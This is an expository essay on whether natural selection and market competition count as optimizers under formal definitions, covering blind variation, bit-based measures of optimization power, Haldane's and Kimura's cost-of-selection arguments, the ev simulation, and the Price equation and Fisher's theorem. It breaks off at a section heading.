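# Evolution and markets under formal definitions of optimization and agency

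## Blind selection and what a definition of an optimizer must specify

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread through a population, or disappear from it, because they affect how many offspring their bearers leave. It has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without foresight. Competition among firms is similarly thought to lower costs and improve products even where nobody planned the overall result. Biologists, economists and philosophers often describe both processes in the language of purpose. Whether this language is more than a figure of speech depends on what optimizers and agents are. Roughly, an optimizer is a process that pushes a system towards states that rank high on some scale, and an agent is something that acts as it does because of what its actions will bring about. Several researchers have proposed exact definitions, and evolution and markets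 meet some of them but not others.

Testing a process against those definitions requires a description of it that doesn't already assume the answer. Blind selection is the description that fits best. It consists of repeated variation, differential retention and copying, and the usefulness of a new variant is not the reason it arises.

### Variation, retention and copying

Evolutionary theorists usually state natural selection as a short list of conditions. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) reviewed the best-known lists, found counterexamples to most of them, and offered his own list. On his account, evolution by natural selection is change in a population due to variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates and that their offspring inherit.

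The word "causes" excludes chance differences in reproduction. If a rockfall happens to crush mostly short plants, average height in the next generation will rise, but height did not affect which plants survived. The inheritance condition requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do. Offspring must inherit the trait, but it need not give them the reproductive advantage it gave their parents. If tall individuals out-reproduce short ones in a single generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if being tall no longer helps anyone reproduce.

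These conditions do not specify where the variation comes from. Godfrey-Smith deliberately does not require it to be random, because selection can act on variation that is already biased towards what is useful, although selection then explains less of the result. Blindness is therefore an extra condition, and it is the one relevant to foresight.

### What "blind" means

The term comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in a 1960 article that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by "blind variation and selective retention". According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), Campbell gave examples and suggested a few criteria instead of a definition. Simonton, who spent decades developing the theory, admits that he once equated "blind" with "random", which Campbell had not done.

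*La epistemología evolutiva en la obra de Donald T. Campbell* (Lamas and Dressino, 2000) reproduces a later passage in which Campbell states the criteria most fully. Variations must be independent of the environmental conditions in which they occur. A correct trial must be no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one. A new trial must not be a correction of the last failure or make use of the direction of its error.

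Read literally, the requirement about correct and incorrect trials means that every variant must be equally likely, but real mutations are not. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, notes that mutation rates differ from one region of the genome to another, that ultraviolet light and some chemicals raise them, and that a change in one direction can be more common than the reverse. She calls Campbell's wording misleading, though she grants that he drew the right distinction elsewhere in the same 1960 article.

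When biologists call variation blind, or "undirected", they are making a claim about its causes. Suppose copying errors turn one version of a gene into a fitter version twice as often as they do the reverse. On a definition that Kronfeldner takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, this mutation is directed only if the imbalance exists *because* the second version is fitter. If the imbalance comes from the chemistry of the molecule, and would have been the same had the second version been harmful, then the variation is blind, even though it is biased.

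Kronfeldner describes the alternative to undirected variation as coupling, in which the factors that decide which variants survive also influence which variants appear. Coupling comes in degrees. At 100%, every new variant is already the useful one and selection is unnecessary, which is roughly how Lamarck thought adaptation worked. Variation is undirected only when coupling is zero. In 1974 Campbell blurred this distinction by explaining "blind" as "unjustified", meaning that nobody knows in advance whether a given trial will succeed. This looser sense covers any coupling below 100%, including an engineer's educated guess, which is not undirected. The strict biological sense is safer here because the looser one would count a good deal of foresight as blind.

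### Filtering once and filtering repeatedly

Not every process that keeps some things and discards others is selection in the full sense. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which no one reproduces and a disease kills members of one type faster than members of another, changing the share of each type. He treats this as part of a selection process rather than an example of one, but concedes that the boundary is unclear and partly a matter of choice.

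A single round of filtering can only pick from what is already there. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, compares it to standing at a locked door with ten keys, where the door stays locked if none of them fits. Cumulative selection makes varied copies of the best variants from one round, filters those, and repeats the process, so each round builds on the results of earlier ones.

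Cumulative selection is powerful when partial success earns a partial reward, and close to useless otherwise. Cziko's example is a thief who has stolen a bank card and must guess its four-digit number. Each wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 possibilities, so the thief will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If the machine lit a lamp for each correct digit, the thief could work out one digit at a time and would need at most 40 attempts.

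Blind selection can also get stuck. Cziko imagines a blood-pressure drug that works somewhat at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose, and best at a high dose. A process that keeps only small improvements on the low dose will stay there. To find the high dose, the process needs either a jump that happens to land near it or a starting population spread widely enough to include it.

### Fitness, drift and a two-type example

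The arithmetic of selection is easiest to follow with two asexual types, A and B, whose generations begin and end together. An individual of type A leaves 1.1 offspring on average and an individual of type B leaves 1. These expected numbers are the fitnesses of the types, $w_A$ and $w_B$. If $x$ is the share of type A now, its share in the next generation is

$$x' = x\,\frac{w_A}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = x\,w_A + (1-x)\,w_B .$$

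This is the replicator equation for separate generations. Each generation multiplies a type's share by its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. If type A starts at 1%, mean fitness is 1.001, so its share rises to 1.1/1.001 = 1.099%, a gain of about a tenth of a percentage point. At 50%, the same advantage produces a gain of 2.4 points. At 99%, the gain is less than a tenth of a point because there are few others left for type A to replace.

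The odds of type A are $x/(1-x)$. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B cancels the mean, so the odds are multiplied by exactly $w_A/w_B = 1.1$ in every generation. To go from 1% to 99%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. Since $\ln 9801/\ln 1.1 \approx 96.4$, type A first passes 99% in generation 97, even though a 10% advantage would be hard to notice in any one family.

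No new variation arises in those 97 generations; retention and copying act on a difference that was there at the start. The process becomes cumulative if a mutant with fitness 1.21 then appears among the A's. Its odds against them also grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the same calculation applies again, with the A's fitness of 1.1 as the new baseline.

Counting offspring per generation works only because the generations are synchronized. It fails in Godfrey-Smith's example, where every individual splits into two, but one type takes one day and the other takes two. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, but the faster type doubles every day while the slower one multiplies by $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41, so the faster type takes over. For most real organisms, including humans, a single fitness number is an idealization of this kind.

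The replicator equation also uses expected numbers in place of actual ones. In a finite population they differ, and the resulting chance changes in the shares of types are called drift. Suppose the population stays at 100 and each new generation is drawn at random, with chances in proportion to fitness. The initial 1% is now one individual. It has about a one-in-three chance of leaving no offspring, and by the standard approximation its line has only about an 18% chance of ever taking over. A variant with no advantage would have a 1% chance, so selection still makes a large difference. In a population of a million, the initial 1% is 10,000 individuals and drift hardly matters. By itself, it would typically move the share by about a tenth of a percentage point over the 97 generations.

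The result alone doesn't always show whether selection or drift produced it. A type can double its share through a real advantage or through luck. Godfrey-Smith argues that even a close match between actual and expected offspring doesn't show that selection was responsible, because accidents can add up to the expected number too. Selection differs from drift in that the difference between the types helps to cause the difference in reproduction.

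### Prices and firms

People easily confuse two processes in markets, the adjustment of prices and the survival or failure of firms or traders. A good's price tends to rise when buyers want more of it than sellers offer, and to fall when they want less. In the second process, firms differ in their methods, and those that lose money close while those that make money expand or are imitated.

In markets, only the survival of firms or traders has the form of blind selection. A price that moves from 10 to 11 is a single quantity responding to a gap between supply and demand, not a member of a population that has left more copies than the others. It moves in the direction that narrows the gap, and Campbell's criteria exclude this use of past error. The arithmetic of types A and B does apply to traders. If one trader's capital grows by 10% a year while another's stays constant, the ratio of the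 first trader's share of total capital to the second's is multiplied by 1.1 each year.

A process can have the form of blind selection without being fully blind. Managers mostly adopt a new method because they expect it to be profitable, and where their expectations are at all accurate, the factors that select among methods also influence which methods appear. This is coupling in Kronfeldner's sense, and its extent will vary by industry.

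### What a test must be given

We can't say whether the spread of type A is optimization without specifying a formal test. Any such test needs a space of states, a baseline or measure over those states, an ordering or target, and a boundary that fixes what belongs to the system. *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sets out the first three explicitly and leaves the boundary implicit. Changing any of the four can change the answer, even if every organism behaves exactly as before.

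The state space determines which changes in the population count as changes of state. If a state records the share of type A, the population moves almost from one end of the space to the other over the 97 generations. If a state records only the total number of organisms, which the food supply holds at a million, the population stays in the same state throughout.

A baseline is the distribution of outcomes one would expect without the process under study, and it determines how remarkable the actual outcome is. Suppose type A has reached 99% of the population of a million. If the baseline treats all shares from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a share of at least 99% has a probability of 1 in 100. If the baseline is drift alone from a 1% start, the outcome is practically impossible. If the baseline includes the two fitnesses, the outcome is close to certain. The *Draft* gives a physical example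 in which probes land on a fog-covered planet and roll together at the bottoms of craters. Their clustering is surprising only to someone who doesn't know about the craters. Optimization power expresses such probabilities in bits, so it also depends on the choice of baseline.

The ordering ranks states from worse to better, but it doesn't have to assign them numbers. On this approach, nobody has to hold the ordering as a preference either, so evolution can qualify as an optimizer even though it has no explicitly represented target. Other definitions are stricter. The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which the *Draft* cites for contrast, reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents, which excludes natural selection.

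Commenters on the post raised a problem with leaving the ordering open. Someone could wait to see what a system does, take its actual path as the ordering, and call the system a powerful optimizer. Even a stone lying in a field would qualify. The post's author accepts the difficulty and considers it solved in a separate draft, but without some such repair, the definition excludes nothing. The same problem arises in biology if someone infers fitness from which organisms survived and then treats the survival of the fittest as a finding. One way to avoid this is to define fitness as an expected number of offspring, which can differ from the actual number.

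The boundary is the easiest of the four to forget. Suppose type A leaves more offspring only because a plant breeder prefers its flowers and sows more of its seed. Biologists seldom need a sharp line between natural and artificial selection, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't draw one. If the boundary encloses only the plants, the breeder is part of an environment in which A has a fitness of 1.1. Extending the boundary to include the breeder leaves the replicator equation and the 97 generations unchanged, but the system now contains foresight, because the breeder pictured the flowers in advance and sowed seed to get them.

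## Optimization power, measured in bits

The simplest formal test takes an ordering and a baseline and returns a single number. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process reached, work out what share of the whole space those outcomes make up, and take the logarithm. If $P$ is the baseline and $x$ is the outcome reached, its optimization power is

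$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(y \succeq x),$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. If the space is finite and there is no reason to weight some outcomes more than others, $P$ can simply count them. Each extra bit halves the share, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky interprets the number as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable such a good outcome would be without an optimization process. He meant it to cover more than minds, and told a commenter who asked about it that he writes of "optimization processes" partly to include natural selection.

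### Ten genes

Suppose an organism has ten genes, each with two versions, 0 and 1, and its fitness is the number of ones. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible genotypes. Selection acts on a population until every member carries the same genotype, which has nine ones. Ten genotypes have exactly nine ones and one has ten, so 11 of the 1,024 are at least as fit as the population's genotype. The score is $\log_2(1024/11)$, or 6.5 bits.

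| Ones in the genotype | Genotypes at least as fit | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 6 | 386 | 1.4 bits |
| 7 | 176 | 2.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |

Going from five ones to six adds 0.7 bits, and going from nine to ten adds 3.5, although both steps change one gene and raise fitness by the same amount. The score depends on how rare the outcome is, not on the size of the fitness gain.

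A genotype picked at random scores about 1.1 bits on average here, not zero. Alex Altair's *Draft* notes the same oddity (its median state gets one bit) and therefore prefers to measure the difference between two states, which it calls relative optimization. By this measure, a population that moves from five ones to nine earns 5.9 bits.

The formula also leaves out effort. Someone drawing genotypes at random would need 93 tries on average to find one with nine or more ones, which scores at least 6.5 bits. If effort doesn't count, the best method is usually to try everything, as a commenter on *Optimization* complained. Yudkowsky's answer was to leave the definition of optimization power unchanged, but to divide by the resources used when measuring intelligence. This is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards while granting that no engineer can yet build a butterfly.

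### The same population under other orderings and baselines

Reversing the ordering, so that fewer ones are better, lowers the same population's score to about 0.001 bits, because 1,023 of the 1,024 genotypes then rank at least as high as the one it carries.

The baseline matters just as much. Counting genotypes equally amounts to assuming that, without selection, each gene would be a one half the time. Suppose instead that mutation is biased, and that mutation alone would make each gene a one with probability 0.9. The chance of nine or more ones is then

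$$10 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1 + 0.9^{10} \approx 0.74,$$

and the score is 0.44 bits. A biologist who didn't know about the bias would credit selection with 6.5 bits for something that mutation would have done by itself three times out of four.

The score also depends on which possibilities are counted. If each gene has four versions instead of two, only one of them good, and fitness is the number of good ones, there are 1,048,576 genotypes. Of these, 31 have nine or more good versions, so a population with nine scores 15 bits. This could be the same population that scored 6.5 bits before, if none of its members carries the extra versions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who examined the measure in 2012, relayed an example from the commenter Tim Tyler. A program has to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. This is worth 33 bits if the printer handles ten digits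 and 66 if it handles twenty, though the answer is the same.

### Reading the ordering off the outcome

Choosing the ordering after the event also gives any outcome a perfect score, and would let even a stone qualify as an optimizer. Suppose a population drifts, without selection, to the genotype 0110100011. An observer who then ranks that genotype above every other can report the full 10 bits.

Yudkowsky's solution is to count the bits needed to state the ordering. Anyone who claims that a process optimizes for something has to state what it is, and the statement must shorten the description of events by more than its own length. Picking out one genotype among 1,024 takes 10 bits, which cancels the 10 bits saved. "More ones are better" is a short rule, but it still takes more than 6.5 bits to write down, so one population with nine ones is poor evidence of optimization. The rule can save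 more than its own length when it describes more data. If ten separate populations all end up with at least nine ones, it saves 65 bits and has to be stated only once. For a single population with 900 ones among 1,000 genes, it would save about 535 bits. An ordering made to fit the outcome never produces a net saving, since with 1,000 genes it saves 1,000 bits and takes 1,000 bits to state.

Altair makes the same argument with probabilities in a second *Draft*, on detecting optimization. Suppose that, before any tosses, the probability that a coin always lands heads is 1 in 10,000. After 20 heads in a row, this trick coin is about 100 times more probable than a fair one, because a fair coin has only about a one in a million chance of producing that sequence. An irregular sequence of 20 tosses is just as improbable on a fair coin, but a coin that had to produce exactly that sequence was so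 improbable beforehand that it remains less probable than a fair one. Altair would set these prior probabilities by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the state in question.

The raw score is trivial if the ordering is derived from the outcome. Subtracting the length of the ordering's shortest description fixes this, but the corrected score is harder to use because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity and, for examples as small as ten genes, the result depends heavily on the description language.

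In some cases no ordering exists. Yudkowsky points out that allele A (an allele is one version of a gene) can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. On his account, a population going round this cycle isn't optimizing, although every step is ordinary natural selection. This is a reason to be careful about treating fitness as an ordering.

### Utilities and uncertain outcomes

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post, examines two refinements. The first replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. The second applies when an action can lead to several outcomes, and averages their scores to get the action's score.

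Averaging gives odd results, because a population can score higher than another despite having lower expected fitness. A population with an even chance of ending at ten ones or at none has an average score of 5 bits and an expected fitness of 5. A population that is certain to end at eight ones scores only 4.2 bits, although its expected fitness is 8.

Armstrong had already found that no simple averaging rule works for scoring gambles, because the scores depend only on how outcomes rank. With eight equally likely outcomes, the best scores 3 bits and the second best scores 2. These scores don't change if the best outcome becomes trillions of times more valuable than the rest, even though a coin flip between the best outcome and a mediocre one would then be far better than a guarantee of the second best.

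The obvious remedy is to use utilities, numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another, but utilities have no natural zero or unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices among gambles are consistent acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, but adding a constant to that function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves every choice the same. A good measure of optimization power should also stay the same under these changes. Altair ran into this difficulty in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), when he tried to define optimization power through the rate at which utility changes.

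The candidate in the 2023 post measures utility relative to the worst outcome and takes the fraction of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. For the ten genes, the utility can be the number of ones. The 1,024 genotypes contain 5,120 ones in total, and those with nine or ten ones contain 100 of them, so a population at nine scores $\log_2(5120/100)$, or 5.7 bits instead of 6.5.

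The post then rejects this candidate because an imaginary outcome, with zero probability and a terrible utility, could push the score arbitrarily low. This seems to be a mistake, since adding an impossible genotype with a fitness of −1,000 raises the score from 5.68 to 6.53 bits. The worse the imaginary genotype, the closer the score gets to the 6.54 bits of Yudkowsky's original measure, because the differences among the real genotypes become negligible by comparison. A weaker objection still holds, which is that a genotype that can't occur shouldn't change the score at all. Fitness has an advantage over utility here because leaving no offspring is a natural zero, and once the zero is fixed, the fraction no longer depends on the unit.

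The post also considers John Wentworth's proposal to convert utilities into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe what happens using a code designed for that distribution. But the number of bits one action saves over another equals its extra expected utility, so doubling the scale of the utilities doubles the bits saved. Neither proposal gives a measure that uses utilities without depending on arbitrary choices about how to write them down.

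### What the world would be like without the process

Armstrong's deepest criticism concerns the baseline, which is supposed to describe how things would have gone without the process. But a complete description of a world includes whether the process exists in it, so a world where type A spread through selection differs from one where it spread through luck, even if A's share is 99% in both. Strictly speaking, then, the outcome that selection reached isn't among the baseline's outcomes. Comparing it with those outcomes requires grouping worlds that are the same "apart from" the process, and Armstrong doubts that this phrase has a clear meaning when the process can affect almost everything.

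The baseline is easy to construct in population genetics. One can record only the shares of the genotypes, then give every genotype the same fitness while leaving mutation and population size unchanged. There is no such procedure for an agent in an open environment. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that finding a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out how likely each outcome is by default is nearly the whole problem of measuring how hard an outcome was to achieve.

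Another worry in the same discussion was that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised and so would find no optimizers. Altair replied that the baseline is a belief about what would happen *if* no optimizer were present, which is different from what the observer actually expects. This reply works for the ten genes because learning exactly how selection brought the population to nine ones doesn't change what mutation alone would have produced.

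Armstrong also stresses that the score measures the result, not any ability behind it, so a dull king can outscore a clever peasant. He doesn't consider this a flaw. In evolution, a high score may therefore be due as much to a favorable environment as to anything about the population.

### Bits per generation

A score for the final state leaves out how long selection took to reach it. In the running example, type A needed 97 generations to go from 1% to 99%. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed a way to measure such a replacement, and *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names him among the first to treat natural selection as a way of acquiring information about the environment. In a finite population without new mutations, a type that has no advantage and starts at 1% has a 1% chance of eventually taking over by drift. Selection makes the takeover nearly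 certain, a gain of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Over 97 generations, that is about 0.07 bits per generation.

The replicator equation shows where those bits come from, because the logarithms of type A's growth factors add up:

$$\log_2\frac{x_T}{x_0} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log_2\frac{w_A}{\bar w_t}.$$

The first generation contributes 0.14 bits, a generation in which A has half the population contributes 0.07, and one near the end contributes about 0.001. The total depends only on A's starting and final shares. If A's advantage were 1% instead of 10%, the same rise would take 924 generations and still total 6.6 bits, an average of 0.007 bits per generation.

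J. B. S. Haldane had found essentially the same result in 1957 by counting deaths. For one type to replace another, carriers of the losing type have to die or fail to reproduce. Haldane showed that the total number of these deaths and failures over the replacement depends mainly on how rare the winning type was at the start and hardly at all on how large its advantage is. In the running example, the total is about 4.4 times the population size. Haldane put the typical total for animals with two copies of each gene at around 30 times the population size, and guessed that a species could sustain about one replacement every 300 generations. Kimura combined this total with his own measure and estimated that a lineage might have gained on the order of 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began, some 500 million years ago.

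Kimura's figure, like any other, depends on its baseline, which gives drift unlimited time. If drift has only the same 97 generations, in a population of a million, then by a standard approximation the chance that type A drifts from 1% to 99% is less than one in $2^{50{,}000}$. The same event, with the same ordering, then measures more than 50,000 bits.

### The speed limit that failed its simulation

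Yudkowsky had tried to derive a hard bound from this line of thought in a 2007 post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has cut the possibilities to an eighth, which is 3 bits. In mammals, selection cuts them to something closer to half, so he concluded that a mammalian gene pool gains at most 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

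Yudkowsky then asked how much information selection can protect against copying errors. A harmful mutation spreads until it has caused, on average, one death. A mild mutation spreads further before this happens, but it still causes one death on average, so every meaningful DNA base uses up the same amount of selection. With about one error per 100 million bases copied and 1 bit of selection available, he reasoned that at most 100 million bases could be meaningful. At 2 bits per base, that is 25 megabytes for a human, whose genome has 3 billion bases.

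Yudkowsky then ran a simulation, and the results contradicted his calculation. Each pair of parents had four children with randomly shuffled genes, and the fitter half of the population bred. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the top of the post and advised readers not to cite his calculation. He kept the looser claim that gains of roughly a bit per generation fit the observed pace of evolution.

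The argument fails for populations that reproduce sexually. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, lets selection acquire information faster than it can in an asexual population. In an idealized example, each individual has 10,000 genes, each of which is either a one or a zero. On average, half of them are ones, and only the half of the population with the most ones breeds.

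- The number of ones varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 50.
- Breeding from the top half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 ones.
- Shuffling the genes recreates variation, so the next generation can do nearly the same again.

The variation shrinks as ones become common, but nearly all 10,000 genes will be ones after about 200 generations. That is an average of 50 bits a generation, even though only half of each generation fails to breed. An asexual population that starts with the same variety and gets no new mutations can only halve the possibilities each generation, so it gains at most 200 bits over the same period.

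The same model gives Wei Dai's inverse-square result. With $G$ genes, selection can repair a number proportional to $\sqrt G$ in each generation, while mutation at rate $\mu$ damages a number proportional to $\mu G$. The two balance when $G$ is proportional to $1/\mu^2$. Real selection rarely ranks individuals so neatly by their total number of good genes, so neither result can be used to estimate how much of the human genome is meaningful. But both show that killing half of each generation doesn't limit selection to one bit per generation.

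Yudkowsky's argument drew on a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, and a LessWrong wiki page leaves open whether Worden had made extra assumptions or was simply wrong. A third possibility is that his limit applies to a different quantity. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to the original, restates the limit as one on the genetic information *expressed in some part of the phenotype*, the organism's observable traits, and puts it at typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. This quantity measures how tightly the values of a trait cluster. In the example, the number of ones can take 10,001 values, so settling on one of them counts as only about 13 bits, or 0.07 bits a generation. A limit on this quantity is compatible with a gain of 10,000 correct genes.

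### Information without an ordering

The most general bound comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They dispense with the ordering altogether. Imagine running the same population many times with selection, and many times with mutation and drift but no selection. Let $\psi(u)$ be the probability of result $u$ with selection and $\varphi(u)$ its probability without. The information that selection has accumulated is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

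$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}.$$

$D$ equals optimization power in the special case where selection eliminates every result below nine ones and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. It is then 6.5 bits with the even baseline and 0.44 bits with the biased one. Reversing the ordering no longer changes the value, because the formula doesn't contain an ordering. For the same reason, $D$ measures only how far selection moved the distribution of results, not whether the population became better or worse at anything.

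It also accounts for failure. Selection raises the single A's chance of taking over a population of 100 from 1% to only about 18%, an average of about 0.5 bits. The 6.6-bit figure applies only when A is almost certain to succeed.

Hledík and colleagues define $D$ at three levels. The population level concerns the exact shares of all genotypes, the genotype level concerns one individual drawn at random, and the phenotype level concerns that individual's traits. Information can be lost but not gained in going from populations to genotypes to phenotypes. In the running example, after 97 generations in a population of a million, a randomly drawn individual is of type A with a probability of 99% instead of 1%, so $D$ is 6.5 bits at the genotype level. At the population level it is tens of thousands of bits, because drift would almost never have produced such a population in that time. Kimura's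 small number and the much larger one with the 97-generation baseline are both correct, but the first describes a random individual and the second describes the whole population.

Their bound applies to the population level and so, indirectly, caps the other two. In one generation,

$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the population size and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 when selection acts on both parents of each offspring. $\langle C\rangle$ is the expected cost of selection. It measures how unequal fitness is across the population, and it can't exceed the variance in relative fitness. For type A the cost peaks at about 0.0016 bits per individual, when the two types are equally common, and adds up to 0.067 bits over the 97 generations. Multiplied by a million individuals, this gives a ceiling of about 67,000 bits, or roughly 700 a generation.

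That is far above one bit, but it is only an upper limit, and how close selection gets to it depends on the genetics. Hledík and colleagues find that, for a given amount of fitness variation, selection gains and keeps the most information when it acts weakly on each of many genes, which is how many human traits appear to work. At the other extreme, they simulate 40 individuals with a single gene, a 5% advantage for one version and a mutation rate of 0.005. After 500 generations, the better version is more probable, but not overwhelmingly so, and the genotype-level information is still below one bit, the most that a single gene with two versions can hold.

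### The ev simulation

The biologist Thomas Schneider had already observed information accumulating in ev, a simulation he published in 2000. Each of 64 artificial organisms has a genome with 256 positions, and a protein is supposed to bind at 16 of them. Part of the genome encodes the rule the protein uses to recognize its sites. In every generation, the program mutates each genome, counts how often each organism's protein binds in the wrong place or misses a site, and replaces the half of the population with the most mistakes with copies of the other half.

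Picking out 16 sites among 256 positions requires $\log_2(256/16) = 4$ bits per site. Schneider measured how far the DNA at the sites departed from randomness. This measure began at about zero and rose to around 4 bits per site. The first organism free of mistakes appeared at generation 704. Sixteen sites at 4 bits each make 64 bits, or 0.09 bits per generation over those 704 generations.

*Does the information increase if there is no selection?* (Schneider Lab, 2002) reports a control run. Schneider used the parameters of the published run, switched selection off and let the program continue for 2,000 generations. The information at the sites fluctuated around a mean of 0.11 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30, so 4 bits is 13 standard deviations above the mean. This doesn't give an exact probability, because each generation inherits most of its DNA from the one before and the distribution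 was only roughly bell-shaped, but the gap is too wide for chance to plausibly explain the 4 bits.

The experiment also avoids the problem of an ordering chosen after the event. The program selects for fewer mistakes, not for information content, and the 4-bit figure can be calculated from the size of the genome and the number of sites before the simulation starts. Schneider aimed the control at William Dembski, a critic of evolutionary theory who had written that evolutionary algorithms do no better than blind search unless a programmer fine-tunes them. The control shows that selection, and not mutation alone, produced the gain, but it can't settle whether a programmer's choices matter, because Schneider himself wrote the rule that counts mistakes.

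## What natural selection increases, if anything

Measuring optimization power requires an ordering of outcomes, and so far an observer has had to choose it. If natural selection always increased some quantity, that quantity could supply the ordering instead. Mean fitness is the obvious candidate, since types with above-average fitness spread at the expense of the rest. As type A rose from 1% to 99% of the population, mean fitness rose from 1.001 to 1.099.

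"Fitness" here has to mean absolute number of offspring. Relative fitness is an individual's fitness divided by the population's mean, so its average is always 1. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that the change in what individuals compete against cancels any gain in mean relative fitness from selection.

### The Price equation

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates these gains and losses for any trait. Let $z$ be an individual's value for the trait, $w$ its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is

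$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring. If taller plants leave more seed, this selection term is positive and pushes average height up. The other term, often called the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It includes the effects of mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

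To apply the equation to types A and B, let $z$ be 1 for an A and 0 for a B. When each type makes up half the population, the covariance is 0.025 and mean fitness is 1.05, so the selection term is 0.024. The offspring of A's are A's, so the transmission term is zero. Type A's share rises by 2.4 percentage points, the same result the replicator equation gives.

The Price equation holds for any population, whatever causes the differences in reproduction. If $w$ is the actual number of offspring, the covariance also includes the effects of luck, such as the rockfall in Godfrey-Smith's example.

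The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta w)}{\bar w}.$$

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness falls only if offspring are, on average, sufficiently less fit than their parents. If each type's fitness is constant and copying is perfect, mean fitness never falls. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives this result for separate generations, showing that without mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original genotypes remain. With mutation, mean fitness can fall, because in a population made up entirely of the fittest possible type, any mutation that changes fitness lowers the mean.

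### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", according to which a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. The theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls, though Fisher himself had constructed an example in which it does. For forty years, most biologists who read the theorem this way concluded that it held only in special cases.

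Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, resolved the puzzle by arguing that Fisher was referring only to the part of the change he ascribed to natural selection. Calculating that part requires the *average effect* of each allele. If an individual's fitness is modeled as a sum of contributions from the alleles it carries, plus an error, the average effects are the contributions that minimize the squared errors. The additive genetic variance, which is what Fisher meant by genetic variance, is the variance in fitness that the average effects account for.

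For a single gene with two copies in each individual, let $P_i$ be the share of allele $i$ and $\beta_i$ its average effect. Mean fitness is $\bar W = 2\sum_i P_i\beta_i$. Between generations the shares change to $P_i'$ and usually the average effects change too. Fisher's partial change ignores the latter:

$$\Delta_F\bar W = 2\sum_i (P_i'-P_i)\,\beta_i = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance. This is the version for separate generations, as *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2016) gives it. It is exactly true, and the partial change is never negative.

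Fisher counted everything else as environmental change. That includes changes in weather, crowding and other species, but also the effects of dominance (where an allele's effect depends on the other copy of the same gene) and epistasis (where it depends on other genes). As Price explained, selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions of a moment ago, but those conditions keep changing, so mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. This didn't trouble Fisher, who thought little could be learned from the total change, since a species whose average growth rate stayed far from zero would either die out or overrun the Earth.

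The sickle-cell gene shows how additive variance differs from total variance. One copy of the sickle allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. When the sickle allele makes up one ninth of the gene's copies in the population, both alleles have the same average success, 0.911. Individuals still differ in fitness, but the additive variance is zero, and the alleles' shares stop changing.

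### One gene and two genes

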